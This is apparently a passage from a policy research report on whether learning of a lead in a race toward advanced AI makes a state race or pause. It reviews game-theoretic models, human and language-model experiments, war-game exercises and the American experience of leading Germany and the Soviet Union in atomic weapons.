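Stafford and Trager found that the pact could hold in some cases where the laggard could do research in secret, and in others where the leader could hide its discoveries. But confirming the lead could make a bargain harder to reach, because a leader that learned it was far ahead might decide it didn't need one.

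### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel and colleagues study a race to superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans in almost every economically important field. Each state can pause, with a safety level of 1, or race, with a safety level of 0.85. A winner that raced therefore has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure the researchers base on expert surveys. A safe victory is worth 1 to a state, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. *C* can be greater than 1, so a state can fear a catastrophe more than it values winning.

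The model has four possible outcomes. In *Preemption*, both states race. In *Trust*, both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause. Formulas in the paper's appendix give the values of *C* that produce each outcome. The table assumes that the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and that luck plays a modest part.

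| Gap | Both race | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.5 | Never | Never | Below 4.1 | Above 4.1 |

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and *C* is 2 for both states. If both race, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning. If it pauses while the laggard races, its chance falls to 62 percent, but the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 6 percent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.45 to 0.51, so it pauses. If the leader pauses, the laggard does better by racing, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Its expected payoff is 0.21 if it races and 0.12 if it pauses.

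Both states fear a catastrophe equally in this example, but only the leader acts on that fear. Because the leader is likely to win anyway, it has more to gain from making its victory safe, while the laggard will probably lose unless it takes a risk.

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause alone, but it also makes the laggard harder to restrain. In a tie, a *C* of 1.6 is enough for a state to pause if its rival does. When the gap is 0.5, the laggard needs a *C* of 4.1. Reducing the winner's advantage, *W*, to 0.7 lowers the threshold in a tie from 1.6 to 0.8. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes. Their evidence supports a rise, but it doesn't show that any government has reached one of these thresholds.

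The researchers attribute Trust and Subversion partly to letting a catastrophe be worse than losing, but the 2013 model already allows this whenever enmity is below 1. If we rescale the payoffs so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe victory is worth 1, enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*), so a *C* of 2 and a *W* of 1 give an enmity of one-third. The more important changes are that luck can decide the winner and that states must choose between a full pause and a race. A leader in the 2013 model can give up exactly as much of its lead as is safe, but in this model it must risk a great deal or nothing.

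Each state also chooses only once. A leader would risk less by pausing if it could start racing again when the laggard came close, as competitors can in Fudenberg and Koh's game.

### When fear of catastrophe doesn't slow the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about fear. In this model, a state chooses between deploying its AI first and letting its rival do so. A failure would harm both states equally, whoever deployed the system, so the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for either choice and cancels out. Each state therefore deploys once the prize covers its costs, however terrible a failure would be.

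The difference comes from their assumptions about what waiting can achieve. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that if one state holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. A state that holds back therefore gives up victory without reducing the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win, and its victory will be safe. Fear of catastrophe can slow a leader only if the leader believes its own caution reduces the danger.

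Fear of catastrophe can also make a leader speed up. Tan considers a state that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it believes its system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 80 percent, letting the rival deploy first adds 10 percentage points to the risk. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants to deploy first. A government confident of both its lead and its own caution could use this argument to justify pressing its advantage.

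### Certainty about the technology and certainty about the margin

Roussel and colleagues find that certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence encourages racing. They represent uncertainty with a number *σ*, and their formula for the chance of winning is the same as Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, with *m* replaced by 1/*σ*. The table above uses a *σ* of 0.1, equivalent to a decisiveness of 10. If *σ* rises to 0.2, racing brings a smaller advantage, and states become more willing to pause. In a tie, the value of *C* above which both states are sure to pause falls from 8.9 to 2.2.

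Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula one of the two states always wins, so *σ* measures how much luck determines the winner. On either reading, *σ* concerns the technology. Both states know the size of the lead exactly throughout, so the finding does not mean that confirming a lead encourages racing.

Stafford and Trager draw the same distinction in discussing the 2013 model, where they argue that the danger comes less from knowing who is ahead than from knowing exactly what it would take to get ahead. A laboratory report could contain both evidence about the margin, such as that the country is six months ahead, and evidence about the technology, such as that a particular method will lead to superintelligence.

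Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would also make a pause easier to sustain, but they have not modeled this. The results of Emery-Xu and colleagues give reason to doubt that it holds in general. In their simulated race, hiding capabilities was safer only when decisiveness was above about 6, which corresponds to a *σ* below about 0.17. If the same threshold applied here, hiding the gap would help at a *σ* of 0.1 and do harm at 0.2.

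## When does a leader that can speed up or pause choose to pause?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model a leader that can change its speed at any time, instead of choosing once as in most of the models so far. Whether the leader slows down depends mainly on how dangerous it is to keep going and on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. The size of the lead matters less, and where it matters, a wider lead makes the leader less willing to slow down.

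The model has two competing firms that care about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm always sees the other's capability, and pacing becomes harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

### How the model works

At every moment, each competitor chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). At full speed, its capability rises by one unit per unit of time. A *safety threshold*, which represents progress in alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

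The more capable competitor sets the frontier. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and in the main examples it becomes more likely as the distance grows. A disaster ends both competitors' profits for good. Until then, each competitor earns

profit = exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability)

Here *α* is the rate at which a competitor's profit grows when it develops at full speed, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's full-speed development shrinks that profit. *α* is larger than *β*, so both gain if both develop at full speed. Development has no direct cost, but competitors value later profits less than earlier ones.

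Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which speeds depend only on the two capabilities and the safety threshold. In one, both competitors always race. In the other, the pacing equilibrium, the laggard races until it catches up with the leader. It loses nothing by doing so, and it adds no danger because only the frontier is dangerous.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. If the threshold catches up first, the leader moves along it at speed *g* while the rival closes the gap. If the rival catches up first, both pause until the threshold reaches their level. Once both are on the threshold, they advance together at speed *g*, with no risk.

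The leader can choose a distance of zero and slow down immediately, or an infinite distance and never slow down. In one example, where safety advances at 0.9 of full speed, a leader already above the threshold does best by racing a little further before it pauses, because it gains some extra growth and safety soon makes up the extra distance.

### Slowing down together and slowing down alone

If both competitors slow from full speed (1) to *g*, each one's profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival's slowdown offsets part of the loss. If only the leader slows down, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)*α*.

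Fudenberg and Koh use these two costs as cutoffs for the *effective hazard*. This is the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk.

| Effective hazard | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing is an equilibrium, and competitors that start level on the safety threshold never pace forever |
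| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, even a joint slowdown does more harm than good. Between the cutoffs, a slowdown is worthwhile only if both sides take part. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

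If two states are competing for power, a rival's progress might hurt each state almost as much as its own progress helps. *β* would then be close to *α* and the lower cutoff would be close to zero, but the upper cutoff would stay the same. Almost any danger would make a joint slowdown better for both states, but neither would have more reason to slow down alone than if *β* were smaller.

### How expectations about the rival change the choice

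In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one-half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard, 0.9, lies between them. The leader is exactly on the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. It can race, or it can slow to *g*, in which case the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time.

| What the leader does | What happens after the rival catches up | Value to the leader |
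|---|---|---|
| Races immediately | The rival also races and never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slows down until caught | Both race | 0.3396 |
| Slows down until caught | Both pace | 0.370 |

The values are total future profits, discounted for time and risk, as a multiple of the leader's current rate of profit.

If the rival will always race, slowing down makes the leader safe only briefly, after which it faces the same dangerous race without its lead. The leader therefore does better by racing immediately. If the rival will also go slowly after catching up, the slowdown leads to permanent safety, which is worth more to the leader than its lead.

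The leader knows its margin exactly in both cases, so knowing it doesn't determine whether the leader pauses. A government would also need to know what its rival would do once the two were level. It can't learn that from a laboratory report, but it might from the rival's past conduct or an agreement.

With these numbers, racing carries an 80 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time, while pacing carries none. But the leader values pacing only about 7 percent more than racing, because it discounts the future heavily and would lose only its own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if competitors also counted the losses to the rest of society, as a government presumably would.

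The example isn't calibrated to AI, so it doesn't show how many months of lead a state could give up. Its discount rate is 3 per unit of time. If a competitor discounted the future at 10 percent a year, one unit would be 30 years and the lead of 0.1 units would be three years.

### Why a wider lead can discourage a slowdown

Fudenberg and Koh prove that widening the gap never turns a leader that would race into one that would pause. In the worked example, it can do the opposite. Their formula gives these values for a leader on the threshold whose rival will pace after catching up:

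| Lead | Value of slowing down immediately | Value of racing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.345 |

Slowing down immediately is better for the leader than racing forever only if its lead is below about 0.29. While the leader waits for its rival, its profit doesn't grow, because its own progress at half speed only offsets the harm from the rival's progress at full speed. The wider the lead, the longer the leader has to wait for the joint slowdown.

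This reverses the result of the 2013 model, where a wider lead lets the leader take more precautions because the race has a finish line and the leader can give up any lead it doesn't need to win. Here, without a finish line, each extra bit of lead keeps earning profit. The leader also can't slow down and keep part of its lead, because the laggard races until it catches up. The leader might be more willing to slow down under an agreement that let it stay somewhat ahead, but the laggard doesn't offer one in the pacing equilibrium.

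If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold slows down no matter how large its lead is.

Faster safety work can move a race into that range. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the effective hazard would fall from 0.9 to about 0.54, but the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. The hazard would then be above both cutoffs, so always racing would no longer be an equilibrium. When safety advances almost as fast as capability, a competitor gives up little speed by continuing to work on safety.

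Greater patience also favors pacing, because a patient competitor gives more weight to the high risks late in a race. But faster safety work doesn't always rule out racing. If risk rises slowly enough as the frontier moves above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium however close *g* is to full speed.

### When safety work is far behind

A leader whose capability is far above the safety threshold never pauses, even though it knows the size of its lead and needs time for safety work more than any other leader.

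A pause doesn't remove the danger from systems that already exist, so the two competitors in the worked example won't choose to pause if they are too far above the threshold. Suppose they are level and 0.1 above it. If both pause, safety catches up after 0.2 units of time, and the chance of a disaster during the wait is about 6 percent. If they are 0.65 above the threshold, the wait is 1.3 units and the chance is 93 percent. At about this distance, they would rather keep growing while they can, because they probably wouldn't survive the wait. A competitor with a lead stops choosing to pause at a shorter distance, because pausing also means losing its lead.

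A confidential report showing a government that it was well ahead of its rivals, but that safety work was far behind its systems, could therefore encourage it to press on. The same government might have slowed down if it had received the report earlier, when safety work was only slightly behind.

This result depends on where the danger comes from. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* assumes that it comes from developing the technology rather than having it, so the danger disappears once both competitors stop development for good, however late they stop.

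AI probably carries both kinds of danger. A laboratory that stops training new models still has its old ones, which someone could steal or misuse, or which could escape its control. It could withdraw the most dangerous ones, but the leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can't do this because capability in the model never falls. To the extent that a state can reduce the danger from its existing systems, a late pause is more attractive than the model implies.

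### Would the laggard give up?

The leader in this model loses a lot by slowing down, partly because the laggard never stops racing. Economists who studied patent races in the 1980s often concluded instead that a laggard far enough behind gives up, so the leader could then slow down without losing the lead.

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains the idea with a running race in which running is painful. A runner who starts well behind may decide the effort is futile, so the leader can win without running particularly fast. Vickers and Christopher Harris turned this into a model in which two competitors take turns spending money to move toward a finish line. Neither gets the money back, and only the winner gets the prize.

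Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each competitor, and covering a distance *d* in one turn costs *d*². Either competitor can cover a distance of up to 10 in one turn without making a loss. The leader is 8 from the finish and the laggard is 12 from it. Finishing in one turn would cost the laggard 144, which is more than the prize is worth. If the laggard spends less and only moves closer, the leader can finish on the next turn for 64, and the laggard has wasted its money. The laggard therefore spends nothing. The leader no longer has to hurry, and can finish by moving 2 per turn for four turns, at a total cost of 16.

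Harris and Vickers (1985) write in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player. But a competitor that values the prize much more can make its rival give up even when the rival is closer to the finish line.

Even a tiny head start can be enough to make a rival drop out. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues study a race that is profitable for one firm but not for two. If the leader can be sure of staying ahead, the rival drops out at the start, even though luck would give it a fair chance of making the discovery first if it stayed in. If the rival can leapfrog the leader, for example by completing an early stage of the research first, it may stay in the race.

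Chance also weakens the effect. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which the leader makes more effort than the laggard, but both slow down as the gap widens. This supports the view that a comfortable lead gives a state room to slow down. However, these models don't include disasters, so slowing down saves the leader money but doesn't make anyone safer.

Laggards don't always give up. Doraszelski (2003) gives the example of the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project was ahead when the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998. The project responded by greatly increasing its pace and moving its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera still completed a draft in 2000 and, in Doraszelski's account, won.

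The main difference between the models is that in the patent models the laggard's effort is costly and second place is worth nothing, while in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model effort has no direct cost and every advance brings profit. AI lies between the two. Development is very expensive, but a laboratory can sell a model that is several months behind the best, and a state can use one. Chinese laboratories have kept releasing new models while that far behind, which suggests that a lead of a few months isn't enough to make them give up. A wider gap, or higher costs from export controls, might discourage them more.

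### How much speed does rivalry add?

If a laggard did give up, the leader might still develop quickly for its own reasons. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a monopolist keeps developing until the rate of disaster exceeds the rate at which further development raises its profit.

Gan's scenario offers an estimate. Its three laboratories, which are equally capable, race partly because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and partly because they compete for a commercial prize. Removing these two forces separately gives the following results, with the time in the second row calculated from Gan's formula:

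| Forces at work | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to AI that surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Competition for the prize only | 3.1% | About 37 | 33% |
| Partial concern for the danger only | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Competition for the prize accounts for 91 percent of the extra risk if Gan removes competition before the other force and 39 percent if Gan removes it after, an average of 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent.

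These figures are weak evidence because Gan assumes the racing speed instead of deriving it. Gan then calculates how much of that speed the other motives can explain and attributes the rest to competition for the prize. If the laboratories were moving fast because they underestimated the danger, this method would still count that speed as the effect of competition.

The method also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because the laboratories would then have enough reason to go that fast even with no prize to win. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent, though the surveys didn't ask specifically about development at full speed. A government that believed such figures might not slow down much even without a rival.

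Gan also considers what happens if one of the three laboratories cuts its research to the level of the common rule. Its rivals cut theirs only partly, from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. But the laboratory that slows down starts with no lead, and each laboratory chooses a single research share for the whole period, so none can respond as a lead opens or closes.

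## What do people do in experiments when they see that they are ahead or behind?

The formal models assume that competitors work out their best response to their position. In experiments, people who are a little behind often take more risks than people in front, but the evidence that a lead makes people careful is weaker. None of the experiments below compared leaders who knew their margin with leaders who didn't.

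### An AI race between pairs of strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this question. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more than Safe, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player further ahead won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

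Only the winner risked a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent cap therefore had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under both caps. Under the 10 percent cap, which the researchers added later, players chose it 64 percent of the time.

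Theory predicts a much sharper response. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of the game in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. In its main version, Unsafe choices fall from 98 percent under the 60 percent cap to 2 percent under the 90 percent cap (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Many of the race models have similar thresholds, where a small increase in danger causes a switch from racing to pausing, but the participants showed no such switch.

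### What being ahead did

After these predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Such exploratory analysis is more likely to find patterns that are due to chance.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. A player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had done so in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For a player who had last chosen Safe and would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, the rival's Unsafe choice raised the chance to about 65 percent.

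Being ahead had the opposite effect, but only in some situations. When both players had last chosen Safe, each extra step of lead made Unsafe less likely (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). One step would lower a 50 percent chance to about 43 percent. But the effect of a lead also depended on the player's own last choice, as adding up the published coefficients shows:

| Choices in the previous round | Coefficient for one more step of lead | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
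|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

So a lead didn't make players more careful if they had just chosen Unsafe. It may have made them bolder, but the published results don't give margins of error for these sums.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that being ahead reduces Unsafe choices, but this claim is stronger than their evidence. The −0.296 result barely passes the usual cutoff of p = 0.05, and it becomes −0.238 (p = 0.113) in a model that leaves out each player's first-round choice. In simpler models that estimate a single effect of position for all players, the coefficient is slightly positive. The researchers also preregistered a type of model that gives each pair its own general tendency toward Unsafe. In that model, the coefficient for a lead is −0.286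 (p = 0.064), and the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players tended to choose Unsafe throughout.

### How players got their leads

Players in this experiment got ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals, so leads were not assigned at random. Unsafe is half a step faster than Safe, so a player who is one step ahead has chosen Unsafe exactly two more times than their rival. Comparing leaders with laggards therefore compares bolder people with more careful ones, which could hide the effect if being ahead makes people more cautious.

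The payoffs also give leaders more reason to be careful than laggards. In a ten-round race under the 60 percent cap, a player who is sure to win gains 1.4 units from one more Unsafe choice. But that choice also adds 6 percentage points to the chance of losing about 115 units, an average loss of about 7 units. A player who is sure to lose gains the same 1.4 units and risks nothing. The researchers attribute laggards' risk-taking to a fear of falling behind, but a laggard with no hope of catching up would also do best by choosing Unsafe.

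An AI disaster could harm even a state that is behind, but the players never had to weigh a danger to everyone. They were also individuals playing for a few pounds, without the advisers, voters or military planners who influence a government.

Both players could see each other's progress throughout, so the experiment can provide evidence about how people act when they have a lead, but not about how learning of the lead changes what they do.

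### Patent races and weightlifting

Competitors in a patent race choose how much to spend rather than how safe to be. *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model and found that people mostly didn't behave as it predicts. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and a widening gap didn't turn the race into a near-monopoly. These results count against the argument that a leader can relax because its rival will give up.

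Weightlifting offers better evidence about risk because athletes must announce the weight they will attempt. A heavier weight counts for more but is more likely to end in failure. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete had six attempts, and their rank typically moved by about six places within a competition. This makes it possible to compare the same athlete at different ranks, which avoids much of the problem that leaders may take more risks simply because bold people end up in front.

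Athletes took the least risk when they were in first place or far behind. They attempted 1.8 kilograms more in sixth place than in first, which is half the usual increase between attempts. Below sixth place, they became more cautious, and from about eighteenth place they took no more risk than the leaders. This resembles the models in which a laggard gambles only if doing so gives it a real chance of winning.

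Leaders were also less likely to succeed with the weight they had chosen. An athlete was at least 10 percent more likely to lift a given weight when in sixth place than when in first. Genakos and Pagliero think pressure is the most likely reason. They conclude that disclosing ranks hinders leaders and makes those just behind them take more risk. But the rankings were public in every competition they studied, so their data show the effect of rank when everyone can see it, but not how athletes would behave if nobody could.

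### Language models in the same race

Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues had language models play the AI race game. In races with three to five players, they compared how often a model chose Unsafe when it was in front, in the middle or last. They also gave some models a *persona*, which described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks.

| Model and persona | In front or tied for first | Middle | Last |
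|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no persona | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano, moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no persona | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Without a persona, GPT-5-nano was more careful when it was ahead, but with a moderate or risk-seeking persona it was less careful. The researchers suspect that this reversal occurs because a player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be ahead. Being ahead or behind made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

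The persona affected choices far more than position did. In the models tested with the full range of personas, moving from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. If a government asked a language model what to do with a confirmed lead, the answer might therefore depend heavily on how officials described their attitude to risk.

These results are a poor guide to how people would act, and the models may not have understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano are also small models, much weaker than the best current models.

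### Role-playing a race between states

Role-playing exercises give players more of a state's options, including espionage, military force and treaties. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies developing increasingly powerful AI. A team can keep its research secret, so its rivals may have to find out how far ahead it is.

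No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. This is surprising because many players worked on AI or its risks, or were training to. But several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, on the last turn, so many of these decisions came in close races, where the 2013 model also predicts little caution. A team that waited on the last turn might also have given up its chance of winning.

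In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In one typical case, China and the Chinese company Tencent learn from public research or espionage that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is close to the most advanced AI, and launch a cyberattack to stop the project or steal the result. Confirming a lead could therefore endanger the leader if the laggard also learns of it. The facilitators came to think the two sides need an agreement guaranteeing each other's autonomy, so that the one behind doesn't see defeat as a threat to its existence. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

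This evidence is informal. It comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The players came from AI companies, think tanks, universities and similar groups, and the published breakdown has no category for government officials.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises run by the research organization RAND, in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through a crisis on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Girven, of RAND, reports 52 runs across nine scenarios, with players including policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. These exercises could show how officials reason about a crisis, but measuring the effect of a confirmed lead would require giving otherwise similar groups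 different information about the lead.

### How to test the effect of disclosure

An experiment on disclosure would have to assign leads at random. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, varied players' starting positions in a patent race. The AI race game could do the same by giving one player a head start of one or four steps. The experimenter would then decide at random whether neither player, only the leader, only the trailing player or both learned the size of the gap. This design would have eight groups and would probably need several times the 172 pairs in the July 2026 analysis.

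The game would also have to hide the rival's progress from players who aren't supposed to know it. In the current version, players who choose Safe can work out the rival's progress from their own earnings, because they earn 1 unit if the rival also chose Safe and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. Showing earnings only at the end would fix this. A disaster should also wipe out both players' earnings, so that the leader's caution protects the rival too.

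Each player would guess the size of the gap before it is disclosed, because the same news can be good or bad depending on what the player expected. The effect of disclosure would be the difference in how often informed and uninformed leaders with the same head start choose Unsafe. If the 2013 model is right, telling both players the size of the gap should make the leader more careful when the gap is wide and less careful when it is narrow. If confirmation encourages leaders to press their advantage, informed leaders should choose Unsafe more often than uninformed ones even when the gap is wide.

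The choice between Safe and Unsafe covers only the leader's own speed. A fuller experiment would also let the leader pay to slow its rival down or offer it a deal. An exercise like RAND's could give officials the same choices, with some groups receiving an intelligence estimate of a six-month lead and others the same briefing without it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) has recommended a related exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Running that exercise with and without an estimate confirming an American lead would show whether the estimate made officials more willing to intervene.

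## What did the United States do when it learned that its nuclear rivals were behind?

In late 1944 the United States learned that Germany had no atomic bomb within reach. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with the bomb, and it expected its monopoly to last longer than it did. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union, which many officials had thought was ahead in long-range missiles, was well behind. The United States did not slow a weapons program for safety in any of these cases. It used its lead to keep materials from a rival, make promises to allies and issue a public warning, but it decided against starting a war while it was ahead.

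Other major events were under way each time, including the war with Japan and the crisis over Berlin. The dates help separate the possible causes, because news of a lead can't explain a decision that officials had already made.

### The end of the race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program. Houghton (2013) writes in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, that American officials believed the German project was well ahead of their own. But Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort, according to Holloway in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, so for about two years the United States was competing with a country that had mostly stopped trying to build a bomb.

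The British may have known early that Germany was behind. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but the Americans did not accept what the British told them.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took control of atomic intelligence in 1943. His organization sent a small team of soldiers and scientists, the Alsos mission, into Europe close behind the Allied armies. Its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist who knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb, so he could not reveal it if the Germans captured him. Some early clues were alarming. In Belgium the team learned that a mining company had shipped more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium to Germany since the occupation began.

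In late November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg, where several German physicists had been working. Their letters and papers showed that by August 1944 the Germans had only just begun work on a reactor and had separated no useful quantity of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. The American project had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction almost two years earlier. Goudsmit thought the Germans had got about as far as the Americans had in 1940.

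The news allowed some caution in planning the war against Germany, though not in the bomb project. General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, asked Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, whether the Allies should attack Germany sooner, and lose more lives, to end the war before Germany had a bomb. Bush told him that Eisenhower could take a couple more years if he needed them.

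The Alsos mission got its own equipment and more staff in early 1945. Robert Furman, Groves's intelligence officer, had expected to wind up its atomic work once it was clear that the Germans had made no progress, and Goudsmit had written to his wife that he might be home around Christmas. But the mission's main job was now to keep German uranium, laboratories and scientists away from the Soviet Union. Groves decided to destroy a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, because the Soviet army would reach it first, and American bombers attacked it in March. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* describes how the team entered a German town the night before Soviet forces were due and removed a large stock of radium.

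Once the United States knew it was ahead of Germany, it turned to staying ahead of the Soviet Union. It had been suspicious of the Soviets before it learned that Germany was behind, and Groves had had instructions since 1942 to keep the project's discoveries from them. When Soviet officials asked for 25 pounds of uranium in January 1943, he sent them about two pounds, two years later.

### Why the Manhattan Project kept going

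The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, eight months after the discovery in Strasbourg and two months after Germany surrendered. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August. Houghton notes that American intelligence had dismissed Japan as an atomic threat because it lacked uranium, industry and enough physicists. According to the CERN Courier, it was common knowledge in 1944 that Japan lacked the resources for a bomb.

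By then the bomb had other purposes. Holloway thinks President Truman mainly wanted to force Japan to surrender and also expected the bomb to help him in his dealings with Stalin. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to a first-strike weapon, and in focus from Germany to Japan. If the shift was gradual, deterring Germany was already becoming a less important reason for the project when the finding in Strasbourg removed it.

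Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is the scientist best known for leaving the American bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He later listed the reasons that colleagues with doubts gave for staying. The most common reason was that they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He believed that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

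Rotblat may have left for other reasons too. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British pushed him out. French scientists on the project wanted to return to Paris and see their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist. This alarmed Groves, and the British could simplify matters by removing everyone in their delegation who wasn't British.

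In a comment on the same article, Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, says that Groves tried to limit how many scientists heard the news about Germany so that they would keep working. If Norris is right, Groves thought that knowledge of the lead could slow the project.

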